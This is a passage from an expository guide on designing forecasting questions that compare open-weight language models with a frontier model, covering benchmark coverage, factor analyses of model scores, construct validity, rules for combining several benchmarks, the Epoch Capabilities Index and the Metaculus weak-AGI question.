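A benchmark can include many subjects and still have narrow coverage. MMLU has 57 subjects, but it tests them all with four-option multiple-choice questions, so its law and virology scores measure nearly the same thing.

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) studied 1,232 models on tests mostly from MMLU. Ilić repeatedly drew two non-overlapping groups of ten subjects and estimated each model's general ability from each group. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.99, so the second ten scores added almost no information about a model's general ability. Ilić and Gignac later studied 591 models and found a correlation of 0.98 between a combined score for law, ethics and philosophy and one for four health subjects.

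One explanation is that larger and better-trained models know more about everything. Another is that every subject is tested with multiple-choice questions, which some models are better at than others. MMLU scores can't show which explanation is right because no subject uses a different format. Either way, recognising the correct statement of a legal rule doesn't show that a model can draft a contract.

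Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 40% used multiple choice for at least some questions, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. They note that multiple choice is easy to score but easy to game, and rarely resembles what people do with a model. A question writer who wants broad coverage therefore has to vary the kind of work as well as the subject.

### The ten domains of "A Definition of AGI"

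An alternative is to decide which abilities to measure before looking for tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each of them. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each of the ten domains contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100.

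| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The plan's main advantage is that it exposes gaps in a model's abilities. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which a conventional leaderboard would not have shown. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can declare success on a favourable selection. It also finds the definition ambiguous, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether performing when prompted is enough.

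The weights have drawn the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions could count as generally intelligent. With equal weights, such a system could still score 90 out of 100. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean for a similar reason, since strength in one domain can make up for failure in another. The rationale for equal weights is that they reward breadth, but Hendrycks and colleagues offer no evidence in their account of the ten domains that speed matters exactly as much as mathematics.

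A more practical difficulty for forecasting questions is that the definition describes tasks but supplies no dataset, and anyone may assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Two resolvers could therefore choose different tests and reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues see the lack of a fixed dataset as a strength, because their definition can outlive any particular benchmark. The domains are also poorly suited to comparing two advanced models at work, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and the definition deliberately leaves out specialised economic know-how, which is much of what people pay for in a model like Astra.

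### How many abilities the scores reveal

If a few underlying abilities explain most benchmark scores, a question writer could choose one test for each and ignore the rest. Researchers have looked for such abilities with factor analysis, which examines which tests models tend to do well on together. In the simplest version, the score of model *i* on test *j* is

*x*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *λ*<sub>*j*</sub>*g*<sub>*i*</sub> + *e*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

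where *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's general ability, *λ*<sub>*j*</sub> is how strongly the test depends on it, and *e*<sub>*ij*</sub> is whatever remains. If the remainders still show a pattern, the researcher adds a second factor, and so on.

Three well-known studies reached different conclusions about how many factors underlie language models' benchmark scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and "language modelling", which here means predicting the next piece of a text. Ilić found one factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used a closely related method and found a large general component and a small second one.

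| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the variation in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 language tasks | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 tests, 19 of them MMLU subjects | One factor: 85% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | First component: about half; second: borderline |

Each answer suggests a different number of benchmarks. If Ilić is right, one good test would rank models nearly as well as twenty. Burnell and colleagues suggest a small set with a few tasks for each of their three abilities. Epoch's second component is high for models that do well at computer use and multi-step tasks but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. On that evidence, a fair comparison needs at least one test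 of each kind, since a list of only mathematics tests would put Claude at a disadvantage.

#### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of language modelling, which made up one of their three factors. Ilić included none, so that factor could not have appeared. Ilić also removed 38 of the original 60 tests because too many models did no better on them than guessing. In a later study, Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none of their 12 tests covered spatial ability and that such a narrow selection may have inflated the general factor.

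The choice of models matters just as much. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model has, or that none has, because it produces no differences in scores. The ADeLe Team mainly explains the conflicting results by this and by the narrowness of the tests. Ilić's models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters, a range so wide that the large ones will beat the small ones at nearly everything. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data is often little more than a proxy for size. That may be too strong for Ilić's data, in which the correlation between size and the general factor was only 0.48.

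The 1,232 leaderboard entries are also not all independent models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard and pointed out that many are modified copies or mixtures of a few originals. Burnell and colleagues had only 29 models, and their three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards, although a second method better suited to small samples produced nearly the same grouping.

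The pattern may also change over time. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models released in 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. With so few models, this is weak evidence of a change at best. The drop doesn't match *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten common benchmarks.

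The three answers are more similar than they appear. The factors Burnell and colleagues found were mostly correlated with each other. One of Ilić's statistical checks supported using two factors, but Ilić rejected this because the two overlapped so much. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures and settled on a general factor plus a separate one for each benchmark. That structure probably summarizes the evidence so far best, with models differing mainly in overall strength and each benchmark also measuring something of its own.

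#### Why a general factor isn't enough

A question about comparable models needs more than one benchmark. A general factor describes differences across a whole population, from very weak models to very strong ones. The answer to the question about Astra will be uncertain only if some open-weight model is close to Astra overall, and models that close differ mostly in ways the general factor doesn't capture. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were within a few points of each other overall, but each led in a different field.

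Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, whichever of two randomly chosen models scores higher on one benchmark will also score higher on a benchmark from another category about 75% of the time. This figure is probably too high for models of similar strength. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with sparse results over long periods show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

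Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why the scores move together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers pay for progress in every field. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. But in a contingent world, an open-weight developer with a small budget would gain little in the fields it neglected, and its scores in popular fields would be a poor guide to the others. Epoch regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view. Until this is settled, it is safer to test every field that the claim includes.

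### What a score is evidence for

Having a separate benchmark for every field helps only if each one measures the ability it is named for. Psychologists call this construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what a test is meant to measure. They had 29 experts examine the 445 benchmarks in their review. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own.

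A benchmark is better supported if its tasks represent all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure, and if its scores agree more with other tests of that ability than with tests of different ones. Epoch's correlations raise doubts about whether benchmarks meet the second condition. If two mathematics benchmarks agree only slightly more with each other than with a coding benchmark, their scores give little reason to label mathematics and coding as separate abilities.

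The labels given to benchmarks are often doubtful. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. Ilić and Gignac classified it as a test of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues classified it as a test of knowledge, but in their own analysis it grouped with comprehension. The ADeLe Team checked 14 benchmarks by comparing the abilities their designers claimed to measure with those needed to answer the questions. The overlap was highest for SciBench, where 40% of the abilities on either list were on both. MMLU-Pro had an overlap of 17%, and nine of the 14 had none. These figures depend on the team's own 18 categories, and a different set might give higher ones.

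A question writer can avoid much of this trouble by making a narrower claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics, and see a problem only when people treat its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning". A benchmark can support the claim "equals Astra at solving hard mathematics problems" but not "equals Astra at reasoning", and the narrower wording makes a forecast no harder to score.

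### From a claim to a list of benchmarks

Costa recommends a portfolio of measures, each with a stated role, because no single measure can replace the others. A question writer can assemble the portfolio in four steps.

1. *List the fields.* The list should come from what people use the comparator for, not from the leaderboards that happen to exist. Next to each field, the writer notes the kind of work involved, such as answering questions, repairing software or producing a report.
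2. *Find a live benchmark for each.* A benchmark is live if someone still runs it on new models, both open-weight and closed, and if a weaker model would still score clearly below the comparator. A high score for the comparator isn't disqualifying. When Astra solves nearly every problem, the benchmark can't show that a challenger is better, but it can still show that one is worse.
3. *Mark the gaps.* Some fields will have no usable benchmark. The question should name them, so that nobody mistakes a Yes for a finding about them.
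4. *Drop duplicates.* Two benchmarks with the same subject and the same kind of work count one field twice. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that models unusually strong on GPQA also tended to be unusually strong on MMLU-Pro, beyond what their general ability would predict, so a list rarely needs both.

High correlation alone does not justify dropping a benchmark from a different field. Coding and mathematics scores may rise together for years and then diverge when one developer changes its priorities, and the question is partly meant to detect that divergence.

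### The fields for GPT-6.2 Astra

CAISI's nine benchmarks are a reasonable starting point because CAISI has already run them on both open-weight and closed models. Some should be dropped, and none covers ordinary professional work.

| Field | Benchmark | Left out as duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | OTIS-AIME-2025, PUMaC 2024, SMT 2025 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro |
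| Software engineering | PortBench | SWE-Bench Verified |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | None |
| Professional work | GDPval, public tasks | Remote Labor Index |

FrontierMath replaces the three contests because DeepSeek V4 Pro had already scored at least 96% on each of them in April. The list also drops ARC-AGI-2, because its abstract puzzles don't correspond to a field in which people use Astra. Outsiders can use GDPval's public tasks to test an open-weight model without waiting for OpenAI, although someone still has to recruit the graders. The list relies on CAISI for three of its five fields, which will be a problem if CAISI stops testing.

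The question is now whether an open-weight model will perform comparably to GPT-6.2 Astra on these five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, natural sciences, software engineering, cybersecurity and professional work. The question does not cover robotics or 3D scenes, where Astra is especially strong, or speech, creative writing, languages other than English, or projects that last for weeks.

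## Combining results from several fields into one verdict

A question that uses five benchmarks also needs a rule that turns the five scores into a Yes or a No. Two sensible rules can give opposite answers about the same model, so the question's writer has to choose one before the question opens.

### The same scores under different rules

Suppose the comparator scores 80 in each of four fields and the margin is 3 points, so a score of 77 is close enough. Model A scores 92, 90, 82 and 50, and model B scores 78, 78, 77 and 78.

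| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The average must be at least 77 | Yes (78.5) | Yes (77.75) |
| The weighted average must be at least 77, with 40% for the fourth field and 20% for each of the others | No (72.8) | Yes (77.8) |
| Every field must be at least 77 | No (50 in the fourth) | Yes |
| Most fields must be at least 77 | Yes (three of four) | Yes (four of four) |
| The model must beat the comparator in most fields | Yes (three of four) | No (none of four) |

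An average lets strength in one field make up for weakness in another. Model A passes even though it is 30 points short in the fourth field. That is fine if the question is about overall progress, but not if someone plans to replace the comparator with model A in all four fields.

Weights let the writer say which fields matter most, but the verdict can then depend on a choice that nobody can defend precisely. With equal weights, the fourth field counts for 25% and model A passes. If that field counts for 30% and the others share the rest equally, model A's average drops to 76.6 and it fails. One compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. It penalises uneven results, so model A gets 76.3 and fails, while model B still gets 77.75. But a single score of zero makes the whole result zero, and forecasters will find the geometric mean harder to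 work out in their heads.

Requiring a pass in every field protects against a weakness like model A's, but the rule gets stricter with each field the writer adds. A model that is close enough in every field might still have only a 90% chance of passing each test, because test results are noisy. If the errors are independent, it would pass every test 59% of the time with five fields and 35% of the time with ten.

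Requiring a pass in most fields is less strict, but it ignores the size of a failure. Model A would still pass if it scored zero in the fourth field. The result also depends on whether the writer counts benchmarks or fields. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 or came within 3 points of it on five of nine benchmarks, a majority. But those five covered only mathematics and natural sciences. DeepSeek trailed by more than 3 points on every benchmark in the other three fields, so it passed in two fields out of five.

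The last rule in the table, pairwise ranking, compares two models only by which did better in each field. It suits a claim that one model is better than another, but not a claim that they are comparable, because model B loses every field even though it never trails by more than 3 points.

### Benchmarks as voters

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a multi-task benchmark as an election in which each task is a voter and each model is a candidate. They call a benchmark "cardinal" if it averages scores and "ordinal" if it uses only the order of the models on each task.

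Ordinal rules avoid the problem that a point may be worth more on one test than on another. But they inherit a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, which is that majorities can contradict each other. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example with three older models and three measures of their answers to questions on formal logic:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
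|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Ranking models by which one wins on most measures can produce a cycle. For example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no ranking of the three models agrees with all of these majorities. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three accuracy and efficiency measures on the 57 subjects of MMLU and found such cycles in 51.

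#### How a third model can change the order

A common way to avoid cycles is to rank models by win rate, the share of its comparisons that each model wins. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, uses this method. However, adding a new model can change the order of two existing ones, even though neither has changed.

Zhang and Hardt demonstrate this with nine tasks. Call the original models P, Q and R, and the newcomer S:

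| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S joins, P and Q each win 10 comparisons and tie for first place. Afterwards Q has 19 wins and P has 16, so Q is alone in first place. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for P, a slip that doesn't affect the order.) S beats P on three tasks but never beats Q, which breaks the tie.

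The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no ordinal rule can escape all such trouble. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem covers any rule that has to produce a consistent ranking from every possible pattern of results on at least three models. Such a rule can't meet all three of these conditions:

- no single task decides the ranking by itself;
- if every task puts P above Q, so does the overall ranking;
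- the overall order of P and Q depends only on how the tasks order P and Q, and not on any other model.

Win rates violate the last condition, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gordienko and colleagues found a realistic case in world history, where they ranked 15 models by accuracy, speed and brevity, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third to fifth, below GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

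The theorem is less discouraging in practice, because real results don't form every possible pattern. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be put in one order such that, on every measure, results get steadily worse on both sides of a single best model. Gordienko and colleagues call this structure "single-peaked" and found it for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, or about 41%. Cycles would also be rare if one general ability explained nearly all scores, since every task would then rank the models in almost the same order.

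#### Averages have a similar weakness

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages, but changes that keep the models in the same order on every task can still change their averages. In one test, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings all scores on the task closer together without, on average, changing which model is best.

In the four-field illustration, suppose the fourth field uses four-option questions and half of its answer key becomes random. Every model now scores about 25% on that half. The comparator's score in the field falls from 80 to 52.5 and model A's from 50 to 37.5, which halves the gap between them. On the overall average, model A moves from 1.5 points behind the comparator to 2.25 points ahead. The benchmark with the widest spread of scores therefore has the most influence on an average, whatever weights the writer intended.

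Zhang and Hardt examined seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks and found a strong trade-off. The more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking changed after irrelevant alterations. This is awkward for anyone who wants broad field coverage, because adding a field is worthwhile mainly when models might rank differently in it.

The choice of tasks matters within a single benchmark too. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) ranked 16 AI systems on dozens of benchmarks and tested how well a few tasks from each, chosen with the results already known, reproduced the full ranking. The correlation was 0.99 for WideSearch but only 0.75 for the hacking benchmark CyberGym. A shortened CyberGym could therefore change a verdict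 even with carefully chosen tasks.

A developer can also influence the vote by training on some of the tasks. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the tasks as voters and this training as bribery, with the developer choosing which tasks to train on so that its model finishes first. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Vote'n'Rank* to replace the average with rules from voting theory, but a different rule only changes which tasks are worth training on.

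Most of these problems disappear when a question compares one challenger with one fixed comparator. Two models can't form a cycle, and a third model can't affect a rule that uses only those two models' scores. The problems return if the criterion is a position on a leaderboard, such as "in the top three", or a win rate against a changing group of models. They can also return if the criterion is an index recalculated whenever new models arrive.

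### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A latent-ability index uses benchmark scores to estimate an ability that can't be observed directly. The best-known one for language models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which adapted it from item response theory, a set of techniques that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

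The method predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* with the equation

score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

*C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability, which is the number the index reports. *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The predicted score is 50% when the two are equal and rises with the model's capability, but the function *σ* keeps it between 0% and 100%.

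The slope, *α*<sub>*b*</sub>, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Predicted score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark such as ARC-AGI separates models well if their capability is near its difficulty, but most other models score close to 0% or 100%. A shallow benchmark separates models over a wider range of capability, but less sharply.

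#### Estimating the numbers

Ho and colleagues used a program to fit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. It started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each number. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) cites better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change.

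#### Missing scores

The method doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They fitted the equation only to the scores they had, without counting the gaps as zeros or filling them with guesses.

Epoch can put scores from different benchmarks on one scale because the benchmarks have models in common. Suppose one model has taken only an easy test and another only a hard one. If enough other models have taken both, their results show how much harder the second test is, so Epoch can compare the first two models. Estimates for models with very few scores would be unreliable, so Epoch now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model.

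Missing scores can bias the estimate because they aren't missing at random. If a developer publishes only its best results, the gaps are where its model is weak, and filling them in from the model's other scores will tend to overstate its performance. Epoch reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards that report both good and bad results.

#### Fixing the scale

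The equation alone doesn't determine the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because the differences between capabilities and difficulties would stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged. Fixing the values requires two more choices, just as a temperature scale needs two fixed points.

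Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

#### What a gap in points means

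A score such as 166 is meaningful only relative to another model's score. The equation implies that a gap of *Δ* points multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by e<sup>*α*<sub>*b*</sub>*Δ*</sup>. A 10-point gap multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points. On a benchmark where Fable 5.1 scored 50%, that gap would predict 54% for GPT-6 Astra with WeirdML's slope and 60% with ARC-AGI's.

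Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives another conversion, in which 5 points on the index roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. METR's measure no longer separates the best models, so relying on this rough conversion for a question that closes in 2027 would be risky.

Small gaps may also be noise. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is almost 7 points wide, more than three times the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

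### What the index can hide

The four-field illustration shows how much an index can conceal. Suppose the four benchmarks are equally difficult, steep and noisy, results from many other models have already settled those values, and no minimum number of scores applies. Under Ho and colleagues' original method, a model's capability would then depend only on its average score, and model A would rank just below the comparator.

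Epoch's current method ranks the models differently. Under the same assumptions, capability depends on the average of ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), the log odds of success, where *s* is the score as a fraction. This average is 1.54 for model A, 1.39 for the comparator and 1.25 for model B. Model A would therefore match a model that scored 82 in every field, and would rank above the comparator despite failing half the tasks in the fourth field. The current method gives model A more credit for scoring 92 rather than 80, because that cuts its failure rate from 20% to 8%.

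Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Their predictions were good on most benchmarks with plenty of data, but some errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Readers can't tell from the index which of two models with equal scores is the better programmer.

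Epoch has partly addressed this with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with 160 overall. A writer could use these indexes in a rule that requires a pass in every field, but they cover only three of the five fields in the question about GPT-6.2 Astra, leaving out natural sciences and professional work.

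#### Who chooses the benchmarks

The program estimates how hard each benchmark is, but people decide which benchmarks to include. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out ratings based on votes comparing two models, because the equation requires scores between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues thought their selection was probably biased toward fields such as mathematics and reasoning.

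The choice of benchmarks affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Developers can also distort the index by optimizing their models for benchmark scores. Epoch cites some evidence that open-weight developers do this more, so the index may understate how far behind their models are.

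Google DeepMind funded the work by Ho and colleagues, and two of its employees were co-authors. Epoch describes the index itself as an independent product to which it has full rights. Anyone can use the published code to repeat the calculation with a different selection of benchmarks.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic uses an internal version of the index, AECI. It combines internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set shared limits on how fast they advance. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, and lower is better. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), compared loss with indexes like AECI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

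Loss is an attractive alternative to a list of benchmarks because it is a single number that doesn't saturate in the usual way. Its main defect is that it misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train it to solve problems and act as an assistant. The figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by a Chinese technology outlet, make this clear:

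| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest pretraining loss but scored 12 points lower than o3. A forecast about what models can do for their users therefore shouldn't resolve on pretraining loss. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding capability indexes, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

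Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse to stay under a limit, since customers don't pay for low loss, whereas lowering an index score would usually require making the product worse. In a question about catching up, an open-weight developer would instead want a higher index score, and training heavily on popular benchmarks is a fairly easy way to get one.

AECI would be a poor source for the question about Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, but some of that gap may exist because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation, because they don't have the internal benchmarks.

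The same model can also score differently on the two indexes. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 on Anthropic's version, about 10 points above its September score on Epoch's. A criterion such as "a capabilities index of at least 170" could therefore resolve either way for Fable 5.1 unless the question writer specified which index to use.

### "Weakly general AI" and the cost of requiring every part

The best-known forecasting question that requires success on every part is Metaculus' question about when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. It requires a single, unified system to meet four criteria, all of which the question's author considered easy for a typical college-educated person.

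| Part | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass as human in a test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the US college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
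| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this 1984 video game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play |

According to Blockchain.News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote on 14 February 2026 that the Atari game was the only part of the question left. *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (Blockchain.News, 2026), which covers a follow-up in March, credits the other parts to three different models: the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. But the question requires one system to do everything. A newer model could probably match GPT-3 and GPT-4 on their parts, so this is more a flaw in the argument than evidence against its conclusion. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a harder problem, because outsiders can't check what a closed model was trained on.

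The Turing test has caused the most disagreement. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four parts because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can look for a system's weak points and change tactics during the conversation, whereas the questions in an exam are fixed. Metaculus' administrators also interpreted the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past Loebner contests had asked Winograd questions. Under that interpretation, a model that fools people in casual conversation wouldn't necessarily pass.

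The Loebner Prize contest can't settle the matter, since it last took place in 2019. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". Forecasters were also divided about whether an AI would pass an equivalent test. On Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters gave a combined forecast of 60%.

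About 1,700 people had made forecasts on the main Metaculus question, which was still unresolved. Their median date was 15 September 2027, and half of the combined forecast fell between March 2026 and June 2031. In March 2026, people were still arguing about which parts AI had completed.

A question that requires every part can't resolve Yes until the last one is met. That is reasonable if the last part is late because it is difficult. But *Montezuma's Revenge* may be late because few developers have a reason to spend 100 hours of play on an old video game, and the Turing test may be late because nobody runs the contest any more. Forecasters then have to predict other people's testing plans, which is the trivial pathway described earlier. Requiring any three of the four parts would have reduced this problem, but the question could then have resolved Yes for a system that couldn't hold a convincing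 conversation.

### The rule for GPT-6.2 Astra

The question about GPT-6.2 Astra will use the every-field rule, so it resolves Yes only if a single open-weight model comes within the margin of Astra in all five fields. People who hear that a model has "performance comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra" will expect that it can replace Astra in any of these fields, and a model like A in the illustration couldn't. The rule also doesn't require weighting the fields, and a new release by a third company can't change the result.

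An index would be easier to look up, but the question could resolve Yes for a model with a serious weakness in one field. Requiring four fields out of five would have the same problem, since an open-weight model could qualify without meeting the cybersecurity requirement.

Forecasters should expect a rule that requires a pass in all five fields to lower the probability of a Yes. If an open-weight model has an 80% chance of passing in each field, its chance of passing in all five is about 33% if the results are independent and 80% if it always passes or fails every field together. Benchmark scores are strongly correlated, so the right figure is somewhere in between.

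Missing results matter more under this rule, because four good scores can't produce a Yes without the fifth. The criteria therefore have to specify who can run each of the five tests and what the resolver should do if nobody has run one of them.

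## Deciding how close counts as comparable

No open-weight model is likely to score exactly what GPT-6.2 Astra scores, so the question needs a margin, meaning the largest shortfall that still counts as comparable. Before picking a number, the question writer has to choose one of four meanings of "comparable", because a model can satisfy one and not another.

| Meaning | What has to be true of the challenger |
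|---|---|
| Non-inferior | If it is worse than the comparator, it is worse by less than the margin |
| Equivalent | It is neither worse nor better by as much as the margin |
| Not significantly different | The test can't rule out that the two models are equally good |
| Level with an earlier frontier | It does as well as the best closed models did some months before |

Under an equivalence rule, a model that beat Astra by 10 points would fail. That makes sense when checking whether a compressed copy of a model behaves just like the original, but not when asking whether open-weight models have caught up.

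### Why "no significant difference" rewards small tests

A benchmark score is an estimate, because a different set of questions would have given a different score and a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

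A gap is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. If a gap isn't significant, the models may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to tell them apart. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that such a result is therefore not evidence that the two are equivalent.

Suppose, for illustration, that a comparator scores 80% on two tests of different sizes, and that the two models' results are independent:

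| Questions | Challenger's score | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66% | −14 points | −31 to +3 | No |
| 5,000 | 78% | −2 points | −3.6 to −0.4 | Yes |

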